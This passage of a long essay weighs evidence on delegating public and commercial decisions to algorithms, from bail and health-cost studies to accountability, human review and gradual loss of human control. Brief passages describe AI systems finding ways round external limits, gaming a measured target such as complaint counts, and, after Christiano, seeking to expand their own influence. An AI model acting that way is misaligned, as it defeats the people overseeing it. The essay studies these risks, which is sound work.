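If 9 of the 80 defendants the model selected for release failed to appear, compared with 12 of the 80 the strict judge released, the model's choices were better for the same number of people jailed. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

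The method can test the model's choice of whom else to jail, but not whether the model would be right to release someone even the lenient judge jailed. It also gives the model the benefit of the lenient judge's own decisions, because she had already jailed 10 people, perhaps for reasons only she could see.

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation that does release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated these people's outcomes from the outcomes of released defendants with similar predicted risk. The model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, but a court could not achieve both reductions in full.

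Judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime fell and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. This is strong evidence that the judges' predictions could be much improved.

The simulation is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a court adopted the model. In the simulation the model's ranking takes effect, whereas a real judge would see a score and could ignore it. A randomised study has since tested that step directly by giving judges risk scores. Other people might also change their behaviour. If prosecutors learned that a certain charge usually led to jail, some might file it more often, and the model's inputs would no longer mean what they did in the old records.

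### Measuring a system in use

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances gives some evidence from a system in use. Because the system includes random control cases, staff also check some requests that the model would have let through. This solves much of the missing-outcomes problem without relying on differences between judges. The model's threefold advantage over random selection is therefore better evidence about deployment than a simulated gain would be.

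But random selection is easy to beat. Meehl claimed that formulas match or beat experts, and to test that, DWP would have to compare the model with experienced fraud officers choosing which requests to check. The existing comparison supports using the model to direct a limited number of checks, as DWP does, but not letting it refuse requests by itself.

Random checks are not possible everywhere. A benefit office can reasonably delay a few low-risk requests for a day to learn from them, but a court can't justify jailing people, or releasing dangerous defendants, at random to improve its statistics. Logistics companies have far more freedom and can run field experiments that directly compare a program's reordering and packing choices with people's.

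### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* how an accurate prediction can still produce bad decisions. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers' data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

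The algorithm gave each patient a score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

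The reason was the outcome the developer chose to predict, which data scientists call the label. The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people's care usually costs more, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work demands, and to problems in the relationship between patients and the health system, including mistrust and discrimination.

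A small invented example shows how this affects selection. The programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $11,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, white | 4 | $12,000 | Yes |
| B, white | 3 | $11,500 | Yes |
| C, Black | 4 | $10,000 | No |

C is as sick as A and sicker than B, but C has missed appointments because the clinic is two bus rides away. The algorithm has predicted all three patients' costs perfectly. More data or a better statistical method would not help C, because the developer chose the wrong thing to predict.

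The real algorithm was similarly good at predicting costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Someone who checked only whether the predictions were accurate for both groups would have concluded that the algorithm was fair. When the researchers simulated a selection that removed the gap in health between the two groups, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

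They also trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of data, changing only the label. In the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The choice of label could therefore nearly double Black patients' share of the places while barely changing the usual accuracy figures.

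Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. If the doctors had chosen patients by predicted health within the same score groups, the share would have been 26.9%. This supports the case for algorithms in one respect, because a better label would have helped far more than the doctors' discretion did.

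### Repairing an algorithm and repairing a judgement

A defender of algorithms can accept the health study's findings and reply that researchers found the fault, measured it and showed how to fix it. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then developed a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Changing only the label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

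It would be very hard to do this with thousands of doctors. An investigator can rerun an algorithm on 10,000 old applications, changing only the applicant's postcode, and see exactly which results change. A loan officer who has already refused someone can't decide the case afresh, and her explanation may leave out influences she didn't notice. A corrected algorithm also applies to every later case, whereas an organisation that retrains biased staff can't be sure the training has worked on all of them.

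The best argument for giving algorithms more of the decisions is that organisations can measure and correct their errors. An algorithm that is slightly worse than the staff this year could be better in three years if the organisation keeps doing this. Nobody has to understand the inside of the model, because an investigator can learn a good deal from inputs and outputs alone.

The health study also shows how much this argument depends on access to data. Obermeyer and colleagues call their dataset a rare opportunity, because it contained the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as patients' later health. Most widely used algorithms are proprietary, and outside researchers can't usually get all of these data. The industry did test its algorithms, but a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used, including this one, measured how well they predicted cost, which could not have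 revealed the problem.

The 84% measures how much better the revised scores matched patients' illnesses in the manufacturer's data, not whether patients became healthier. At the time, the researchers only hoped to bring the change into a later version. Like the gains in the bail study, the figure shows what a health system could achieve by acting on better predictions.

Auditing can also work inside the organisation that uses the system. DWP, for example, decided to retrain its model after its own fairness assessment. But DWP also chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do about them, which is awkward when the results reflect badly on the organisation. With systems built on language models, a developer may change the underlying model while the deployer's instructions stay the same, so last year's test results may no longer describe the system in use.

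### The conditions for delegating well

The strongest evidence for algorithms comes from problems where people agree on a goal and can measure it. The bail study, for example, measured whether defendants returned to court. The health programme's goal was less clear because its managers wanted both to help sick patients and to save money. The developer decided how to balance those aims when it chose which outcome the algorithm would predict, before any hospital employee saw a score. When people disagree about the goal, an algorithm can apply one side's choice consistently, but its accuracy is no reason to prefer that choice.

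Conditions also have to stay fairly stable, because a model's training data come from the past. A fraud model trained on claimants with regular wages may do badly when many claimants move to irregular gig work. Fraudsters may also learn what triggers a check and avoid it. Staff can also be slow to notice such changes, but a few employees comparing odd cases may spot one before it appears in the annual figures. An organisation that relies on a model has to look for these changes deliberately, by checking recent outcomes against the model's predictions. It also needs some way of deciding cases while it repairs the model.

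Someone must also run the tests, and they need access to the right data and the authority to act on the results. A supermarket that orders too much milk pays for the waste, so it has good reason to measure its errors. A benefit office that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the claimant appeals, and checking a sample of its refusals would take staff time and might increase the amount it has to pay out. The case for delegation is therefore strongest in decisions like restocking, where the organisation bears the cost of its own mistakes. An algorithm could still be better at deciding benefit claims than the staff it replaces, but the office has much less reason to find out.

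## The case that delegation weakens accountability

When an organisation has little reason to look for its own mistakes, outsiders have to question its decisions. Critics of delegation argue that algorithms make those questions harder to answer. A decision that one official used to make and defend now depends on the work of several people, and perhaps none of them can explain all of it. Governments usually respond by having an employee check the algorithm's output, but the critics say this mostly changes who takes the blame.

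### Who is to blame for a wrong refusal

In a hypothetical case, a council refuses a woman help with her rent because a model has scored her application as likely fraud. The developer trained the model on records from a city with much lower rents, so her ordinary rent looked suspicious. The vendor quoted an accuracy figure from the same city. A council manager set the threshold, and a caseworker signed the refusal. Each of them can truthfully say the mistake depended on someone else.

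In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability that she associated with computers, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount. The other three could also protect the council and its suppliers. The developer can dismiss the rent problem as a "bug", on the grounds that all software has bugs. The council can blame the computer, as if it were a moral actor. And the vendor may own the software without being liable for the harm it causes.

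When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find who is to blame for a mistake. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine is involved, there may be no one to blame. People normally blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control, and Matthias held that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do. Society must therefore either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

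Matthias's argument has a limited scope. It doesn't apply to Robodebt, which followed a rule that its operators could read. In the housing example, a competent developer could have predicted that a model trained on low rents would do badly where rents are high, even though nobody could have predicted this particular refusal. Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. One argument is that people who knowingly release an unpredictable machine are responsible for taking the risk, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite that nobody foresaw.

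That reply is less convincing when everyone took reasonable care and the system still went wrong. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then. But a tribunal can still make the council explain itself, pay the woman and change its process, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. The responsibility gap is therefore a bigger problem for blame than for accountability.

In practice, someone usually gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest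 operator.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

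The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose detectives follow up 100 matches, of which 4 are right, and their checks expose nine in ten of the wrong ones. About 10 wrong matches would remain alongside the 4 right ones, so even diligent detectives would mostly be pursuing innocent people. The Detroit officers could have declined to make the arrest, so it was reasonable to blame them. But blaming only them meant that nobody had to explain why the department was using such an inaccurate system.

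### From caseworkers to system designers

Political scientists call caseworkers, police officers and teachers "street-level bureaucrats" because these workers apply public policy to individual people. They have discretion, meaning room for their own judgement. They face a constant dilemma because they must treat everyone alike and yet respond to each person's circumstances.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers were moving this discretion away from street-level officials. In some large agencies those officials had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. The paper appeared years before agencies began using modern machine learning, and its argument applies just as well to software that follows simple rules.

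Suppose the law says that a claimant keeps her benefit if she had a "good reason" for missing an appointment. A caseworker would once have listened to her reason and judged it. Now a designer writes a menu that offers only illness, bereavement and a court date. A claimant whose bus broke down has nothing to select, and the system stops her payment. The designer, who will never meet the claimant, has narrowed the law for everyone, perhaps without realising it, and legislators may not know that anyone made that decision.

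Bovens and Zouridis wrote that technology had "virtually perfected" the implementation of the law, and worried mainly about the designers' discretion and about fairness in difficult cases. Moving discretion from caseworkers to designers can help accountability, because an auditor can check one menu far more easily than 10,000 caseworkers' decisions. It weakens accountability when courts and parliaments keep questioning caseworkers about choices that designers made, or when they cannot find out what the designers chose.

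### Information, explanation and consequences

Busuioc examines how AI affects each of the three parts of accountability in Bovens's definition, the first of which is information. A deep neural network may combine thousands of features using millions of weights, so even its engineers may not know which facts about a person affected a decision. Other models are simple enough to read, but their vendors keep them secret. American freedom-of-information law lets the federal government cite trade secrets to refuse requests about outside companies' software.

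The vendor of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, for example, has not disclosed its source code. Without access to it, reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, had to collect people's scores and check who had reoffended to find what they considered bias against Black defendants.

The second part is explanation. Programs for explaining opaque models often build a simpler model that approximates the original, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones. A full explanation also has to cover the value judgements in the design. COMPAS's vendor answered ProPublica by defending a different standard of fairness, and a score generally can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

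An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. The tool marks 75 people in group A and 25 in group B as high risk, and 60% of those marked in each group reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but the tool wrongly marks 30 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend, and only 10 of the 70 in group B. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Busuioc objects that computer scientists were debating this after courts had adopted the tool, and says people who know criminal justice should have settled it beforehand.

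The third part, consequences, depends on the other two, because people who can't find out how a system treated them can't easily show that it was wrong. In *State v. Loomis*, the trial judge cited the defendant's COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The vendor had not told the court or the defendant how it calculated the score, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process.

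Much of this opacity is avoidable. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. She recommends that public bodies prefer models that people can understand. She holds managers responsible for buying tools that allow officials to give reasons, and officials responsible for the decisions they make with those tools. This leaves no gap in responsibility, but it is fair to officials only if managers have bought such tools. An official who must answer for a score whose workings are secret, produced by a tool her managers bought, is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

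### Whether people are easier to hold to account

Large organisations diffused responsibility long before they used AI. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a decision in which everyone works competently. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. The analyst might have written that a new depot would pay for itself only if fuel prices stayed low. If that condition is lost before the recommendation reaches the executive, they approve the plan without knowing that it depends on low fuel prices.

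Hill says this separation between the people who form a judgement and the person who authorises it is "not unique to AI". The same condition could get lost between three human advisers. He suggests that AI increases the speed and volume of the material reaching an executive, and makes it easier to produce explanations that look complete. This is plausible, but his article is theoretical and offers no data on whether organisations that use AI lose more of these conditions.

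A defender of algorithms can go further and argue that automation improves accountability. A caseworker may not remember why she refused a claim two years ago, but a system can log the inputs, the score and the version of the model. Critics reply that organisations often don't keep such logs. Busuioc notes that many algorithms used in high-stakes public decisions, such as those about benefits, lack audit trails. Where a log exists, the deployer or vendor usually controls who sees it. It is also hard to tell from a logged click on "approve" why an employee agreed.

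Whether an AI system is easier to hold to account than a large office of caseworkers therefore depends on how the organisation sets it up. It is easier if the system is well logged and outsiders can test it, but harder if the system is secret, because a tribunal can at least question a caseworker in person.

### Green's argument about human oversight

Governments often respond to these concerns by requiring a person to be involved in the decision. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on controversial American risk tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". By "human oversight" Green means only human review, in which a person judges individual outputs. His argument has three steps:

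1. People are bad at reviewing algorithms' outputs.
2. Policies that rely on review therefore make flawed systems look safe, so governments adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.
3. When such a system causes harm, its managers and vendors can blame the reviewer.

For the first step, Green relies on experiments and field studies in which people accepted bad advice and overrode good advice. He finds that none of the three kinds of policy solves this problem. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without checking them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and do so more harshly when the defendant is Black. "Meaningful" review usually means that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and considers all the evidence. But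 explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

Reviewers may also struggle because judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

*Loomis* is Green's main example of the second step. The Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and unfair, and responded by telling judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if scores can't change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they can, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

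The third step is that agencies might like these policies because they can take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame employees for its failures. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service said the algorithm was only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

The first step is an empirical claim, and better design could weaken it. Green himself calls the limits of improved review an open question. He mentions promising methods, such as asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence for the second step is a set of examples in which officials used human review to defend a system.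 These examples don't show how often an agency would have rejected the system without the option of human review.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system with an unjust purpose, such as expanding surveillance. He is right, but his objection is to the system's purpose and would apply equally if people did all the work.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

Two papers from 2026 extend Green's argument to newer AI systems. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to object. In each case, the organisation's records would still show a completed review.

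Reviewers may approve most of a model's recommendations because the model is good, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't really checking. Kasneci and Kasneci propose measures that include how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. Suppose reviewers in two offices each approve 98% of a model's recommendations, and managers then slip 50 wrong recommendations into each office's work. If one office catches 45 and the other catches 5, only the first has a working check, even though their approval rates were the same.

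Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They argue that the phrase makes sense in robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person in that loop can steer. A benefits system usually has no such loop, since it takes in data from many sources and sends out a decision. In their view, organisations use the phrase to reassure people without showing what the human does, much as companies use "greenwashing" to appear environmentally responsible. They also point out that some European rules apply only to decisions made without human involvement, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a person takes part.

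Both papers are arguments, and neither measures how common fictional oversight is. Wilson and colleagues do usefully suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. An organisation could measure that effect by planting errors and counting how many the person catches.

### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Green wants governments to examine a system before they adopt it, rather than ban algorithms or let them decide without human reviewers. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages.

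In the first, the agency must justify the system in writing. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be banned however accurate they become. For other high-stakes uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here depends on rigorous testing, openness about the code and training data, and how much harm a mistake would do.

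| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

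If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. These tests go beyond the impact assessments that some laws already require, which examine the algorithm but not the people using it.

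In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green bases this stage on a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or refusing the technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they took the comments into account, as American agencies already do with new regulations.

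This would make it harder for leaders to shift blame to the people below them. If Detroit's police leaders had needed approval, they would have had to defend the system's error rate in public before anyone used it. After a wrongful arrest, people could have asked them why they thought officers could catch so many wrong matches. Green would still hold the officers accountable, but he would consider whether people can do the task they were given.

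One weakness of the proposal is that the agency writing the justification has an interest in the answer, as DWP does when it assesses its own model. Councillors may also lack the expertise to challenge the justification. A vote offers limited protection to unpopular groups, since a majority may be happy to approve a harsh fraud model that will never be used on them.

Green also makes human decision-making the default wherever evidence for an algorithm is missing. That is sensible if existing staff decide reasonably well, but the research on noise and on bail suggests that they often don't, and nobody requires them to pass a test before they continue. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. A council could make the comparison fairer by requiring the agency to report the error rates of both its current process and the proposed one.

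## Ordinary technology or gradual loss of control

Under Green's proposal, public bodies would judge one system at a time. Other writers have considered what happens when thousands of organisations hand over more decisions to AI every year. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI improves gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

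### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model that can read medical letters (invention). A software firm builds a product that summarises letters for disability benefit claims (innovation), and a few caseworkers start using it (adoption). Then the department rewrites its procedures, retrains its staff and perhaps asks parliament to change the rules on medical evidence (diffusion). AI changes how the department decides most claims only in this last stage, which may come years after the invention.

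A different obstacle slows each stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan points to a gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a 20-step benefit claim without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Such an agent would impress people in a demonstration but make too many mistakes for a benefit office to use.

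People also take time to learn new tools. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Organisations can be even slower. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

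They expect particular caution where mistakes can do serious harm, and medicine is their main example. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from simply doing what a chatbot recommends.

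Narayanan predicts that most future work will be specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. A route planner, for example, might set the limits on drivers' hours and deal with blocked roads while AI chooses the routes. Forecasts that AI will replace a profession have failed before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections still show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have a skill AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

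Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, even if developers can't make its goals match people's. Many limits on an AI system are outside it. If a bank blocks any payment above £500, a purchasing agent can't exceed that limit by becoming better at purchasing. But the limit works only if the agent can't find a way round it and the company chooses to keep it. The guide acknowledges that someone could accept the argument about slow adoption and reject this one.

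### How institutions could come to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

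Their mechanism starts with competition. Suppose a distributor pays staff £1,000 to check every 1,000 orders that an agent places. The agent makes 10 serious mistakes per 1,000 orders, and each would cost the firm £150. If the staff catch them all, they save £1,500 and the checking pays for itself. A better agent then replaces it and makes 4 such mistakes, so checking saves only £600. A rival that stops checking is now £400 better off per 1,000 orders, and the distributor must do the same or accept lower profits, even though nobody in this example wants to take control away from people.

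As more firms make the same choice, they need fewer employees. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

Institutions then have less reason to respond to people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore citizens who pay little tax. A government that taxed mainly AI companies' profits might be in a similar position. The same could happen within a single department. A minister who wants to refuse more benefit claims currently needs thousands of caseworkers to cooperate, and some may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If software decides the claims, the minister needs far fewer people to cooperate.

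Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can harm each other as well as keep each other in check. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, just as tobacco companies did. Attempts to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. For example, if automation destroyed most jobs, the government might tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes. If they also got their news and advice from AI systems, they might find it harder to organise against a government that cut their payments.

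In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say in how society develops. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land or energy, and humanity may die out. The early steps are much easier to believe than the last ones, because businesses already respond to costs as the distributor does, while no modern economy has run without human labour. The paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure how far the process has gone. It does suggest useful measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised, but surveys of AI adoption don't record either of these.

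In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process six years earlier. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't, and thought this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A benefit office that told an AI system to reduce complaints might get a better service or a complaints form that few people could find, and recorded complaints would fall in both cases. Christiano also feared that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, which might eventually lead to a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that AI systems will seek influence, because in their account ordinary incentives are enough.

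### Whether organisations will be cautious enough

Software agents may spread faster than earlier technologies. A retailer that already uses planning software doesn't need new buildings or machines to adopt an agent. Its vendor can add one in an update, and a manager can give it more authority by changing a setting. Agents might also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as connecting old databases.

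Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now deliver new capabilities to users immediately, and think this has probably sped up diffusion slightly. But they say AI tends to speed up parts of a process that weren't causing the delay. If a benefit claim takes six weeks because the office is waiting for a hospital's letter, an agent that reads the letter in a second makes little difference. Their reply is fairly convincing for benefit claims but weaker for restocking, where much of the work consists of calculations and messages between computers. Their figures on chatbots and doctors are also weak evidence of how quickly companies will give agents authority.

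The claim that organisations are careful where errors do serious harm also leaves out who suffers the harm. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot may face a malpractice claim, whereas a benefit office can save money by wrongly refusing applicants. The Robodebt scheme is hard to explain if governments automate slowly wherever mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing when limited to organisations that bear the consequences of their own mistakes. They might agree, since they call it "as much a prescription as a prediction", and stronger liability is a way of making organisations bear those consequences.

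Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant "mundane". They say their central claim is about how a technology comes to affect society, and admit that many readers find this claim almost tautological. It is hard to refute, because both large and small effects could fit it. They do say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

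Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, so slow adoption is not evidence against their view. The two sides disagree about whether organisations that have time to keep people in control will also have a reason to do so. Liability can give them one. If a court made the distributor in the earlier example pay customers £200 for each mistake, on top of the £150 it already loses on each, four mistakes would cost it £1,400 and checking would be worthwhile again.

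Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. A better agent could also make the rule ineffective even if nobody evades it. If the distributor's next agent makes only 2 mistakes per 1,000 orders, those mistakes will cost £700 in all, including compensation, and the £1,000 check will again cost more than it saves. Even customers might then prefer lower prices to the check. An argument for keeping people involved would have to rest on the influence people have because they are needed, which neither the distributor nor the court has counted.

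### Power without work

People can have power over work they don't do. Shareholders can replace a company's directors without knowing how to run a warehouse. Retired people vote and own property. A court can order a department to pay a claimant even if no judge could have built the department's software. If these rights survive, owners and citizens could direct an automated economy and live on its profits.

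Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may keep their formal rights but lose influence. Politicians might still vote on laws, but rely on AI systems to draft and explain them and predict their effects. They also cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't guarantee power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

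Historical evidence does not clearly support either side. Being needed does not guarantee people protection, since slave owners needed the people they enslaved. But a government does not necessarily stop listening to its citizens once it has a source of income besides taxing them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it is only a partial test because it still taxes its workers. Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to think that automation would weaken one of the supports of democracy, but they haven't shown that elections, courts and property rights would fail without that support.

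The owners of AI companies might also keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools from two AI companies, whose owners gain influence as a result. Another suspects that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents. A law that limited the companies' power might do little about these agents, because perhaps nobody would control them.

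The argument also depends on how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could do most human work, governments and companies would still need people, and the largest effects that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not happen. Even then, a single benefit office could automate enough of its work to stop depending on its caseworkers.

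### Undoing one delegation or all of them

Organisations often automate in small, reversible steps, but a series of such steps can be very hard to reverse. Suppose a retailer automates its forecasting, then its ordering, routing and shift planning, and tests each system before relying on it. A month later it could return routing to staff, because the other systems would keep running and some of its former planners still work there. Ten years later the planners have retired, and suppliers' agents expect a reply within seconds. To take back all four tasks, the retailer would have to rebuild a department while competing with retailers that don't pay for one.

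A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's view could answer that the retailer had ten years to notice the problem and could have kept a few planners' skills up to date. That is true, but those planners would cost money every year and might never be needed. A company is more likely to pay for them if it expects to bear the cost of a failure or if a regulator requires it to. Even a retailer that wanted to return to human planning might wait for its competitors to do so first.

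Reliance on AI may also change the people who are supposed to stay in control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a risk to human autonomy and, according to the trade publication Computer Weekly, warns that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* mentions one of the report's examples, a study in which clinicians became less likely to detect tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. These are effects on individuals, so they don't show that whole institutions are escaping human control. They still pose a problem for Narayanan's prediction about work, because people whose job is to control AI need the skills to notice when it is wrong.

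### Where the four views disagree

Supporters of delegation, critics worried about accountability, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Kulveit and colleagues could all accept that organisations will use more AI, but they differ on four points. Not every writer addresses all four directly, so some entries below are inferred from their views.

| Disputed point | Delegation improves decisions | Delegation weakens accountability | AI is an ordinary technology | People gradually lose control |
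|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Often not, and their overrides can make decisions worse | Often not, so review gives false reassurance | They can, and this will be much of their work | Less and less, as AI works too fast and on too large a scale |
| Do organisations correct wrong decisions? | Yes, if they measure results, and one repair helps everyone | Only if outsiders can discover and challenge the errors | Yes, if institutions are resilient and adapt | Less and less, as institutions stop depending on the people they harm |
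| Does someone answer for them? | Yes, if the organisation keeps good records and allows tests | Often the wrong person, such as the nearest employee | Yes, through liability, professional codes and regulation | Formally, but those who answer may have little real control |
| Can organisations undo delegation? | Yes, if they have another way to decide cases | Sometimes, but it is better to reject a bad system at the start | Probably, because slow adoption leaves time to change course | One system at a time perhaps, but not all of them together |

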